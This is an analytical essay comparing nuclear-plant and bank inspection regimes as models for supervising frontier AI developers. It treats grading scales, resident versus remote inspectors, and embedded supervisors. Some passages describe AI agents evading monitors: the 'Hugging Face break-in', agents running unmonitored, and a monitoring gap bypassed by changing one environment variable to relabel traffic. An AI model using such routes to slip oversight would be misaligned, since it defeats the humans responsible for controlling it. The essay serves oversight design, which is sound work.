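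The serious colours are more consistent, but they measure only added risk, not how well a plant is managed. The average number of findings above Green has been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than between 2000 and 2014. Changes to the security thresholds contributed to the fall, but NRC staff attribute much of it to plant improvements that reduce the risk added by any given equipment failure. A company that adds a third generator can therefore neglect one of them for longer before it gets a White finding. That makes sense as a measure of danger to the public, but a company with bad maintenance habits may neglect something more important next time.

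The NRC separately checks whether a company has bad habits. If inspectors link at least 20 findings in a year to human performance, or 12 to the way the company finds and fixes problems, the NRC identifies a "theme" and tells the company. If the theme persists, the NRC opens a formal issue. This check depends on inspectors writing up small problems, and the NRC has now decided that they should do so less often.

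### What changed after Executive Order 14300

The NRC cut inspection hours and changed how it grades findings in response to President Trump's order and to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress had already asked for a more efficient system.

Since 18 May 2026, inspectors have used new criteria to separate minor problems from Green findings. The NRC moved these criteria into the manual that covers the colour ratings, so that less depends on each inspector's judgement. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance. At least one member of staff formally objected to the new screening before the commissioners approved it, but the NRC has not published the objection.

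The NRC also revised the Action Matrix that month (*Change Notice 26-022*, 2026). Until then, enough White results in the same cornerstone could move a reactor to column 3. Now a reactor can collect several of them and stay in column 2. The company must look for a common cause, but the NRC no longer has to respond with the wider inspection. White findings the company identifies itself now leave the reactor in column 1, and inspectors review how the company dealt with them as part of their routine work.

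There is a good argument for treating companies more gently when they find their own mistakes, since a company that expects the same penalty either way has little reason to look. But a White finding represents the same risk no matter who found the problem, and the regulator now checks the company's explanation less thoroughly.

The commissioners disagreed about the package that included these changes to the matrix. Three of the five approved it in part and disapproved it in part, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026).

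The commissioners then went further than the staff had proposed on engineering team inspections, ordering one every three years instead of every year. They also decided that the NRC would stop running the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. By 2028 the companies will run them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

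The NRC plans to assess the combined effect of all its changes within two years of finishing its wider rule revisions. By then it will have fewer inspection hours and fewer recorded findings to judge from, so a decline in a plant's standards could be harder to see. Emergency shutdowns and serious equipment failures will still show up, but usually later than bad maintenance does. In *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, raises the broader objection that the White House weakened the NRC's independence in 2025 by giving its own budget office oversight of the agency's rule-making.

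### Grading failures at an AI developer

An AI inspector could not do the pump calculation, because AI researchers have no agreed list of the events that could lead to a catastrophe and no reliable figures for how often the safeguards fail. The safeguards also may not fail independently. Unlike a pump, an AI agent could learn to hide its actions from a monitor, and if it did, it might well be able to hide them from a similar one. Because new models come out so often, an estimate for one might not apply to the next.

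Some people conclude that the American method can't work for AI because, without a measure of risk, a regulator could not show that one failure was ten times worse than another. A developer could then dispute every grade. Supporters of discretionary supervision argue that if nobody can write down the right numbers in advance, a regulator should have experienced staff with broad access who can investigate whatever worries them and decide what to do. Bank supervisors in the United States work somewhat like this, examining how a bank manages its risks and demanding more information when the answers are poor.

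The second view is more convincing about inspections than about penalties. The NRC used to grade plants largely by judgement but stopped in 2000, partly because the results were inconsistent. ONR still relies on judgement, but it has clear legal powers and decades of experience with the same sites. A new AI regulator would have neither the NRC's numbers nor ONR's experience, and the companies it regulated would have a lot of money at stake in each decision.

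The missing measure also rules out less of the American system than it seems to. The NRC already grades security and emergency planning without core damage frequency. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, also covers events that harmed nobody but left fewer layers of protection. An AI regulator could grade incidents in a similar way, by what got through and what was left to stop it:

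| Grade | Example at an AI developer | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | One safeguard failed briefly and the others held | Developer corrects the problem and records it |
| **2** | A safeguard was down for a long time, or several failed together | Inspectors check the developer's explanation |
| **3** | An agent got past every safeguard, but staff stopped it before it affected anyone outside | Developer restricts similar work while inspectors investigate |
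| **4** | An agent broke into outside systems or caused other serious harm | Developer stops the activity until the regulator agrees that it can resume |

The Hugging Face break-in would be a grade 4. The middle grades matter more because they cover near misses, in which a company may have avoided harm only by luck.

For this to work, developers would have to report incidents within a fixed time and keep complete records of what their agents did. The regulator would need to define each safeguard, so that a developer couldn't count a weak filter as a layer of protection. It would also need a rough equivalent of the pump's days out of service, such as agent-hours without monitoring. Ten agents running unmonitored for an hour would be 10 agent-hours, and 1,000 agents for six hours would be 6,000. The second failure wouldn't necessarily be 600 times as dangerous, because the danger also depends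 on what the agents could do and what they had access to.

Before using the scale to impose penalties, the regulator should test it by having several teams of inspectors grade the same past incidents. If their grades differ, it could rewrite the definitions or, as the NRC does, give the difficult cases to a panel. It should also treat developers more leniently for problems they find and report themselves, at least for the lower grades, because inspectors would depend on the developers' records for much of what they know.

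Even with a good scale, the regulator couldn't tell how much total risk a developer was creating. A company with no reported incidents might have excellent safeguards or monitors too weak to detect problems. Inspectors would have to test the monitors to find out.

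## Whether being on site finds what matters

American plants have resident inspectors and British plants don't, but comparing the two countries' safety records probably couldn't show whether residents help. No published study appears to have isolated their effect this way.

### Why comparing the two countries doesn't work

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether resident inspectors reduce the risk. Britain has nine operating reactors. If each had a core damage frequency of 20 in a million a year, like the plant in the failed-pump example, the country could expect one such accident about every 5,500 years. If doing without residents doubled the risk, it could expect one about every 2,800 years. A few decades of operation would be too short to tell those two rates apart.

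Researchers could count smaller events instead, such as emergency shutdowns, but the countries differ in too many other ways. Eight of the nine British reactors use gas to cool the fuel, while every American commercial reactor uses water. One company runs all the British stations, and many companies run the American ones. The countries also have different rules on which events a company must report.

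Anderson (1987), in *An international comparison of the impact of safety regulation on LWR performance*, compared water-cooled reactors in several countries between 1975 and 1984, when the American ones performed comparatively poorly. But he studied safety regulation as a whole, and the introduction of resident inspectors was only one of many changes to American regulation in those years.

Comparing American plants before and after they got resident inspectors has the same problem. The Three Mile Island accident happened while the NRC was still posting the first residents. Afterwards, companies retrained their operators, the NRC required new equipment, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Any improvement in the 1980s could have come from those changes. Every site has had residents since 1981, so there are no American plants without them for comparison.

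### How much inspectors miss

The number of problems inspectors report isn't much of a guide either. According to GAO, the NRC found 12,170 safety violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, and there were 107 plants, each with at least one inspector. That is roughly 19 violations per plant per year, which could mean that inspectors were catching nearly everything or only a small part.

The economist Jonathan Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to try to estimate the violations that inspectors miss. The number of violations an inspector reports depends on how many there are and what share of them she notices, so he modelled the two separately. For the violations, he used a Poisson model, which gives the chance of each possible number of events when events happen at random around an average rate. He added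 the chance that an inspector fails to detect a violation. He also allowed for violations that last from one inspection to the next, since the next inspector may find what the last one missed.

Comparing inspectors' reports on the same plants can help estimate how many violations they missed, even though nobody recorded that number. In a simplified example, Ann and Bob each inspect the same two plants. Ann reports six violations at the first plant and two at the second, and Bob reports three and one. Bob finds half as many as Ann at both plants, so he probably misses more. Both find three times as many at the first plant, so it probably has more violations. If Ann finds 60 per cent of violations, the first plant had about ten and Bob missed seven of them.

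But the comparison can't show that Ann's share is 60 per cent. For that, a researcher has to estimate the total, and the estimate is only as good as its assumptions about how violations arise and how long they last.

Macher, Mayo and Nickerson report in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap* that Feinstein found individual NRC inspectors varied significantly. Their own study covered more than 14,000 US Food and Drug Administration inspections of drug factories. After allowing for differences between the factories, they found that some inspectors were 30 per cent more likely than the median inspector to impose a sanction, and others were 20 per cent less likely. Training and experience explained part of the gap.

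Feinstein compared inspectors with one another, not residents with visitors, but his result casts some doubt on the view that being based at the plant is what counts. A poorly trained resident may well find less than a good visitor, so a fair test of residence would have to account for differences between inspectors.

NRC managers once estimated that their inspectors see or evaluate about 5 per cent of a plant's activities, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. If an inspector picked that 5 per cent at random and found three mistakes, there would be about 60 in the whole plant. Inspectors actually concentrate on the riskier work, so the real total is probably lower, but the company still has to find most of its own mistakes. The Union therefore argues that when the NRC finds a mistake, the company should fix the faulty calculation or pump and also work out why its own reviews, tests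 and audits all failed to catch it.

Those internal checks can be very weak. The Union of Concerned Scientists (1998) followed ten American plants from November 1996 to January 1998 and collected more than 200 reported problems. Plant workers found some, NRC inspectors found others, and some became obvious when equipment broke. The companies' internal auditors found none. This is decent evidence for having outside inspectors of some kind. The group often criticises the NRC, but in its review of events in 2010 it praised on-site inspectors for "outstanding catches" at the Oconee, Browns Ferry and Kewaunee plants. It is unclear whether visiting inspectors would have made the same catches.

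### Davis-Besse, with residents

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors throughout the years when acid was eating a hole in the lid of its reactor.

The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor's lid, called the vessel head, is about 17 centimetres of steel with a thin stainless lining. The control rods pass through it in metal tubes called nozzles. If a nozzle cracks, water seeps out and evaporates, leaving boric acid behind. Under the right conditions, the acid dissolves ordinary steel quickly.

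There were signs for years. By 1999, fine rust was clogging the filters of the air monitors around the reactor so fast that staff changed them every couple of days instead of about once a month. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* describes a photograph from the refuelling shutdown in spring 2000 that shows rusty streams running down the head. The owner, FirstEnergy, assumed water was dripping from equipment above and restarted the reactor.

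In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. In August, NRC headquarters asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut its reactor down, but agreed to let it run until 16 February. In early March, while repairing a cracked nozzle, workers found a hole the size of a football beside it. Only the lining, less than a centimetre thick, was holding in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

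A member of the U.S. House recalled at a hearing that the NRC's inspectors had until then rated every aspect of the plant's performance Green. The NRC gave the failure a Red finding and later fined the company more than $5 million. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over its employees' false statements to the NRC.

An NRC task force reported in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It said that the NRC, FirstEnergy and the wider industry had failed to follow up what they knew about such leaks at other plants, and that the NRC had not put together the information it already had about Davis-Besse. The task force recommended training inspectors to keep a questioning attitude and to recognise the signs of leaking coolant. GAO concluded in 2004 that inspectors had known about some of the signs without seeing what they meant. It added that the NRC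 regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, and so inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses had played a large part in the decision to let the plant run into February.

So residents can be at a plant for years without recognising a serious fault. They couldn't have seen this one on their daily rounds, since nobody inspects the head while the reactor is running, but they could have asked why there was so much rust in the air filters. A visiting inspector would probably have known less about the filters, so the case is better evidence for training residents, and for sending a specialist when they find something they can't explain, than for relying on visits. Headquarters shares the blame, because officials there decided to wait.

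The NRC had also been reluctant to look at how a plant's managers and staff treat safety, because it saw that as the company's business. When GAO (2006) reviewed the NRC's inspections, the agency was changing them to examine this more. NRC officials acknowledged that they still had to find out whether the changes would help them notice a plant in decline before something serious happened.

Diablo Canyon in California is a smaller example of what walking around can miss. In April 2020 the resident inspectors recorded a complete check of the pipes and valves in the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators. In July one of the pipes leaked because it had corroded under its insulation. An NRC staff review recommended telling other plants about the problem.

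### THORP, without residents

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield dissolved used nuclear fuel in nitric acid to recover uranium and plutonium, inside thick concrete cells that nobody could enter. In one cell, the liquid passed through a hanging tank that staff weighed to keep track of the nuclear material. The tank could move more than its pipes could withstand, and one pipe eventually broke from metal fatigue.

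The leak may have begun as early as July 2004. Staff found it with a camera on 20 April 2005, by which time about 83,000 litres had collected on the floor of the cell. The liquid contained roughly 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium. The cell's steel lining held the liquid, and nobody was hurt.

The warnings were mostly in the company's own records. A gauge that should have detected liquid in the cell's drainage sump wasn't working properly. Staff had found uranium in a sample from the sump months earlier but had not acted on it. They finally looked when the accounting for nuclear material showed that less had arrived at the next stage of the process than had left the previous one. The company's inquiry blamed part of the delay on a "new plant culture", meaning that people thought a modern plant was unlikely to leak.

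The nuclear inspectors, then part of the Health and Safety Executive, had the right to see any of these records. The executive prosecuted the company for breaking three licence conditions, and a court fined the company £500,000 in October 2006.

A resident might well have spotted the sample result, since American residents read the plant's logs several times a week. She might also have accepted the company's explanation, as the residents at Davis-Besse did. Hundreds of people who knew THORP far better than any inspector worked there every day, and they didn't notice the leak for months. Nobody could see it just by being in the building. Someone had to read the records with some suspicion, which can be done from an office in Bootle if the company sends all of them.

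Nobody found either fault by walking round the plant. At Davis-Besse, headquarters staff had learned of a problem at another plant and asked for an inspection, and the hole was found during the repairs that followed. At THORP, the fault came to light because the figures for nuclear material didn't balance. Regulators need to follow up problems from other plants and check the figures, whether or not they have resident inspectors.

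### Working from home in 2020 and 2021

The pandemic came closer to an experiment in remote inspection. From March 2020, NRC resident inspectors worked mostly from home. They followed their plants through electronic records and by phone, and went in for events or for work they thought they had to see. The regional offices postponed some team inspections and did parts of others remotely. The NRC also postponed the mock attacks that test the guards. ONR stopped most routine visits at about the same time and moved much of its inspection work to phone and video, but its inspectors could still visit sites when they needed to.

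Both regulators concluded that they had kept adequate oversight. An NRC staff review found that inspectors could read documents and join meetings from home, but that remote work didn't replace watching people do a job or walking through the plant. ONR kept a mix of visits and remote work afterwards. Each regulator was assessing its own performance and had an interest in reporting that the public had stayed safe.

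Two years without a serious accident is weak evidence on whether presence matters. Even if remote work had doubled the risk, the chance of core damage at any American reactor in that time would have been under 1 per cent, using the same 20 in a million as before. The fall in Green findings in 2020, and the rise afterwards, are slightly better evidence. Inspectors found fewer small problems while they were away, as expected if presence matters. But there were also fewer inspections of every kind, and managers may have been reluctant to raise minor faults with short-staffed plants.

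It is also hard to generalize from how well remote inspection went in 2020, because the residents working from home had already spent months or years at their plants. They knew the layout and which shift manager would give a straight answer on the phone. An inspector who had never worked there would have known neither, and the pandemic didn't last long enough to show what happens when nearly all inspectors lack that experience.

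### Do AI inspectors need to be in the building?

Those who favour supervising AI developers remotely point out that the safeguards are mostly software and records. Many of a developer's own engineers could do their jobs from home. A specialist working remotely could also examine the same safeguard at three companies in one week and notice that one company's version is worse.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners permanently in the offices of the largest ones, but British bank supervisors mostly don't. Either way, large banks send in regular reports, some of them daily, and their managers meet the supervisors often. Supporters of remote supervision expect AI to be more like banking than nuclear power, and would send inspectors on site mainly for the most sensitive tests.

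Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to work on site, although they accept that a remote employee's access could in theory be enough. They worry that remote evaluators would often test a copy of the developer's monitoring system and would struggle to confirm that it matches the original, which changes constantly. When METR examined Anthropic's monitoring, it found a flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

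That is a strong argument for giving inspectors access to the live systems, but a weaker one for basing them on site. A government could require a company to give remote inspectors the same live access, just as the NRC's access rule covers inspectors who aren't based at the plant. Even inspectors in the building read most records through software that the company controls, so being there doesn't ensure that the logs are complete.

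A check like the one that uncovered the THORP leak would do more. If a developer's computing records show that its agents ran for 10,000 hours in a week, and its monitor has records for 9,200, 800 hours went unmonitored. An inspector can compare the two figures without being on site, but they need to come from separate systems so that one mistake, or one agent, can't alter both.

The case for being on site is stronger for what inspectors can learn from people. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site reviewers things they would not put in a formal document, perhaps including worries they haven't raised with their managers. Reviewers could also attend meetings, ask a quick question when something looks odd, and notice when what they have been told doesn't match what people do. Nuclear inspectors say much the same. In 1996 The Christian Science Monitor's *Walking the Beat With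 a Nuclear Patrolman* followed John Macdonald, the senior resident inspector at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, who said the way to learn what was really going on was to ask a reactor operator.

How much an inspector learns by being on site depends on where the staff work. If half the safety team works from home, the inspector may learn more from the company's internal message channels than from conversations in the canteen. But the company can read those channels, so an employee with a serious worry may prefer to talk in person, or to ring the inspector in the evening from her own phone. A regulator should let staff reach inspectors in all three ways.

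Security is the other strong argument for working on site. A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. Some tests require access to the weights or to the model's internal calculations. If evaluators run these tests from outside, the developer has to open a route over the internet, and someone who stole an evaluator's password might be able to use it. In the developer's building, evaluators can use its machines in a locked room and take nothing away.

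Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators on site may overhear conversations about unrelated projects and pick up methods that a competitor would want. They suggest keeping evaluators physically apart from work that isn't under review, and making them wait before they can join a competitor. Nuclear inspectors would recognise the drawback of physical separation, because an evaluator behind a locked door with an escort won't have many chance conversations.

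Most of the disagreement goes away if one asks about particular tasks:

| Task | Better place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agents' records | Remote | There is far too much for a few people to read, so it needs software and a larger team |
| Comparing several developers | Remote | The same specialist can look at all of them |
| Checking that every agent was monitored | Remote | It needs figures from two independent systems |
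| Tests that use the model weights | On site | The weights stay on the developer's own machines |
| Trying to break out of a live test environment | On site, at least at first | The developer's engineers can explain the set-up and stop the test if it goes wrong |
| Finding out how staff treat alarms | On site | People may describe the procedure and do something else |
| Investigating an incident | Both | Interviews are easier in person, and much of the rest is reading records |

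The volume of records to read can be enormous. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research had about 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and they relied heavily on AI tools to do it.

The pandemic suggests that inspectors could spend their first months mostly on site, learning the systems and meeting the people who run them, and then do more of the work remotely, with regular visits. They would need to return for longer whenever the company rebuilt an important system or the people they knew left, which could happen quite often at an AI developer.

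Governments could also run a better test of whether on-site inspectors find what matters than the nuclear regulators ever have. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some American banks, on a timetable fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) found that federal supervisors downgraded these banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because both examined the same banks, differences between banks can't explain the gap. An AI regulator could alternate on-site and remote teams at the same developers in the same way.

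The regulator could also plant faults to test its inspectors. Breaking a reactor's emergency pump for such a test would be dangerous, but an AI developer can safely switch off monitoring for a few harmless agents or send an alarm to a mailbox nobody checks. Suppose a small group plants 20 such faults and tells neither the on-site team nor the remote team. If the on-site team finds 13 and the remote team finds 8, the regulator can directly measure what each team misses, which Feinstein could only estimate. With so few faults, the gap could still be due to luck, so the group would have to repeat the exercise. It would also have to swap members between the teams in case one had better inspectors.

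## What proposals for embedded staff at AI developers take from each regime

An inspector who finds a gap in an AI company's monitoring can do little about it unless she has a right to see the records and her agency has the power to act on them. The fullest argument for giving officials both powers draws mainly on bank supervision. The familiar model of an inspector based at the site comes from nuclear power, but many supporters of this kind of oversight treat on-site placement as optional.

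### What supervision means

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as public servants overseeing particular companies, with the power to impose consequences when a company breaks the law. Supervisors can gather non-public information without first opening an investigation, by reading internal documents, interviewing employees at any level and sitting in on meetings. They also have discretion over when to step in and how firmly. The approach grew out of banking, where supervisors may examine a new product before it goes on sale and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

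The law would prohibit an AI company from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless it accepted supervision. The supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results, and by sharing good safety practices between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

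Other supporters of supervision add that it should be continuous and dedicated. Supervisors would receive information all the time, as they do from large banks, and occasionally examine one subject more closely. The same people would stay with one company long enough to know it well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups.

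Suppose an AI developer's weekly report shows that agents now write most of the changes to the software that monitors other agents. A supervisor who has followed the company for a year knows which engineer to ask about it. She reads the company's risk assessment, goes to the meeting where staff approve such changes, and learns that two people are approving forty an hour. She suggests they slow down. If the managers refuse, her agency can require a limit and hold back the next release until they accept it, even if no rule exists about agents and monitoring software.

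### Five reasons to want it

Companies learn to pass checks they can predict. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up a car's exhaust only during the test. Supporters of supervision want officials who can ask for anything at any time, because a company can't prepare for a question it doesn't expect. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that scheduled reviews give a developer time to tidy its documents and influence how its staff behave.

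This is a good argument for surprise inspections, but they don't require a permanent team. Food hygiene inspectors in Britain and inspectors of American drug factories arrive unannounced and then leave. An AI company is harder to inspect without notice, because outsiders need vetting, company laptops and supervised access before they can see much. A team that already has these can ask a difficult question the same day. Even a permanent team will miss things. Banks forbid staff to discuss work on personal phones so that supervisors can read the messages later, but traders can still talk in person without leaving a record.

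Supporters also argue that these companies are hard to understand from outside. METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, which covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. An agent could avoid the monitoring by changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, to give its traffic a different label. Someone testing the model through an ordinary customer's connection could not have learned that the label existed.

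Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, explain why knowledge of this kind may not last at financial companies that use AI. A supervisor could once inspect a bank's credit scorecard, a short list of factors with fixed weights, and trace each factor to the bank's documents. The AI models these companies now use are rented and keep changing. AI developers own their models, but the objection about change applies more strongly to them than to banks.

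Bank supervisors, however, mostly judge how a bank manages its risks, and check the data themselves only when a question is important or the answer seems doubtful. An AI supervisor could likewise ask how a developer decides that a model is safe, and rerun a test whose result looked odd. The weakness of this method is that a company can follow a sensible process and still get the wrong answer.

Speed is the best of the five reasons. Most outside testing happens around a model's release, when its developer may already have been using it internally for months. During that time the model could escape its test environment, make the next model less trustworthy, or be stolen. Some models are never publicly released, so tests tied to release would miss them. Wills argues that supervisors could learn about new abilities a company has discovered but not yet announced.

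Outside reviewers who visited for one week every three months would be absent for 12 weeks out of 13. A company might change its monitoring the day after they left, and the reviewers wouldn't see the change for almost three months.

Extra reviews could fill some of these gaps. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a large gain in ability, a change to agents' permissions or the failure of a safeguard. But often only the developer knows that a trigger has occurred, so the reviewers would depend on the developer to tell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants developers to file confidential reports on how far they have automated their own research, both every quarter and whenever something important changes.

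Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds it reasonable in principle to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model had met them. Under continuous supervision, an inspector could make that decision, but someone would still have to set the criteria.

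The fourth reason is the scale of the possible harm. Supervision is expensive, and a government would not assign 20 people to a company whose worst mistake would do little damage. Wills accepts, though, that many of the gravest AI risks are speculative. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would rather apply existing laws, industry by industry. Supporters of supervision reply that a government can watch closely for now and impose strict rules only if the danger becomes clearer. That answers the objection that rules would be premature, but companies would still bear the cost of hosting supervisors, and hackers would have more people to target.

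Finally, there are few companies to supervise. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. Twenty supervisors for each of ten companies would be 200 people, compared with the NRC's 150 or so resident inspectors. If each cost $500,000 a year with overheads, the total would be $100 million. Ten companies that each spent $1 billion a year on AI research could pay that with 1 per cent of their research budgets. The number of companies could grow as powerful models become cheaper to build, and a government would then have to choose which ones should get a full team.

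*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's longer 2025 paper, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve their aims, where those aims matter more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. The first condition is the hardest to establish, because surprise inspections, compulsory incident reports and liability for damage might together prevent a lot of harm, and no government has tried that combination on AI developers. The best evidence against relying on them is how quickly things change inside these companies, since inspections happen only at intervals, and incident reports and lawsuits usually follow the harm.

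### Is it only nuclear power and finance?

Continuous, dedicated supervision exists in the American meat industry as well as in nuclear power and finance. Some supporters say it exists only in the latter two, because no other industry is dangerous and complicated enough to justify the cost. But Charnock and colleagues point out that American companies can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The inspectors examine the carcasses and can stop the production line, which is more than a resident inspector at a reactor can do on her own authority. The Department of Agriculture inspects more than 6,000 meat, poultry and egg plants, so a government can afford a constant presence at many sites.

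A meat inspector's work is narrower than a bank supervisor's, though, because the inspector looks for disease and dirt and has little reason to ask how the board makes decisions. The claim about nuclear power and finance is therefore roughly right if it means wide discretion over how a complicated company manages its risks, but wrong if it means officials who are always on site. Wills also counts aviation, food and drug safety, and environmental protection among the fields that use supervision.

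The claim has a different problem in Britain, where neither the nuclear inspectors nor most bank supervisors are resident. Both can still count if residence is optional, but "continuous" then has to include a phone call and a planned visit from ONR's site inspector. American nuclear inspectors also have less discretion than the comparison with banks implies. They check a plant against limits in its licence, and the Action Matrix restricts what the NRC may do about the result.

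On-site access can be limited, as it is for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. They can make unannounced visits, but a government can reject individual inspectors, have its own staff accompany them, and confine routine inspections to agreed points in a facility. An AI developer could offer similar terms and truthfully say that it had inspectors on site. The NRC's rule on "unfettered access" protects resident inspectors in the US from most such restrictions.

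### What bank supervisors missed in 2023

*Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) begins with the spring of 2023, when regulators closed three banks that officials had supervised: First Republic Bank, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. They were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history by assets, unadjusted for inflation.

The Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank that April and found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, found that it had struggled to staff the team assigned to Signature.

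These failures show the danger of giving supervisors discretion more than the danger of denying them access. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors already had access to its records and had identified serious weaknesses, but they could send another warning instead of acting more forcefully, and often did. An AI supervisor would face the same temptation with a company that employs better-paid experts and promises to fix the problem within a month.

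American banking law forces regulators to act at certain points. It divides banks into five groups by their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, and requires stronger action as the cushion shrinks, somewhat like the NRC's coloured findings. A fixed scale like this can make officials act only if it measures the right thing. It didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose official capital stayed in the top group almost until the bank failed, because the rules let it leave out most of the losses on bonds it had not yet sold.

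### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI developers with banks, but they start by asking which developers should be regulated. They argue that this should depend on a feature of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, rather than on a feature of the model, as in most earlier proposals.

Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. That month OpenAI released a preview of o1, which worked through a problem before answering and did better the longer it worked. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding.

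Computing power is also hard to count. If a training run crashes and staff restart it from an earlier point, a company could argue that the lost work should be excluded. It could also use a model that the law covers to find a training method that needs less computing power, then train a new model that falls below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities.

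One proposal's illustrative threshold would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI last year, or plans to this year. A company might try to avoid this by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but with so few AI companies, this would be easy to spot, and regulators already treat banks under common control as one group for some purposes. Anthropic's framework combines a threshold for computing power with one for revenue or research spending.

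A spending threshold would miss a small company that copied a dangerous ability cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer for the many developers behind the frontier.

The choice of trigger also affects what a supervisor may look at. A law that covers only models might not apply when a foreign government steals a secret training method, an employee sabotages a safety system, or a company quietly abolishes the committee that was supposed to prevent either. None of these problems is a property of a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with drugs and banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it, but a mistake inside a bank can quickly make its products risky.

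Condition 36 of a British nuclear site licence requires the company to keep enough money and suitable staff to run the site safely, and to control changes to its organisation that might affect safety. An operator that wanted to close its safety department would have to assess the effect first, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation could intervene. A rule to stop AI companies from dissolving their safety teams could start from this condition.

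Ball and Ramakrishnan are neutral on inspection itself. They describe a range of possible duties, from publishing information to nuclear-style regulation with operating licences, "continuous inspections", security clearances and formal training for staff. They say AI companies could conceivably face something that strict, but they don't recommend it, and they add that they may disagree with each other about the details.

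### Principles with regulators in the office

Schuett and colleagues come closest to combining the British and American approaches. Under their proposal, developers would follow broad principles and might also have to submit a safety case before releasing a new model. Regulators would need investigative powers and wide discretion to correct bad practice. Schuett and colleagues also tentatively suggest that it "might even make sense" for some regulators to work in developers' offices.

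An official based in a developer's office could help counter the confirmation bias that Leveson saw in safety cases. An official who attended meetings where staff disagreed about a test could notice if the safety case left out the disagreement. ONR's specialists have to find such gaps by reading, asking questions and visiting.

The arrangement could also lead regulators to share the industry's view. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to watch for signs of this while working closely enough with developers to learn from them. An official who has helped a company improve its safety case may not be the best person to judge it later. The NRC partly avoids this problem by having headquarters staff, not resident inspectors, make licensing decisions.

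### The features side by side

The table compares eight proposals with the NRC, ONR and American supervision of the largest banks. "Continuous access" means outsiders can see the company's work at any time. "Physical residence" means the outsiders' normal workplace is inside the company. "Graded consequences" means a scale, set in advance, that links the seriousness of a finding to the response. A dash means the feature plays no significant part.

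| | Detailed rules | Safety case | Permission before key steps | Continuous access | Physical residence | Dedicated team | Graded consequences | Government employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NRC** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **ONR** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| **Largest US banks** | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
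| Wills | – | – | Partly | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Supervision with dedicated teams | – | – | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Schuett and colleagues | Later | Yes | Partly | Perhaps | Perhaps | – | – | Yes |
| Charnock and colleagues | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
| Khanna's planned bill | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Unclear |
| *Certified Safe* | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
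| Belfield | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | Partly | – |

Bank examiners count as only partly resident because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, while other supervisors do more of their work remotely.

### What people borrow and what they leave out

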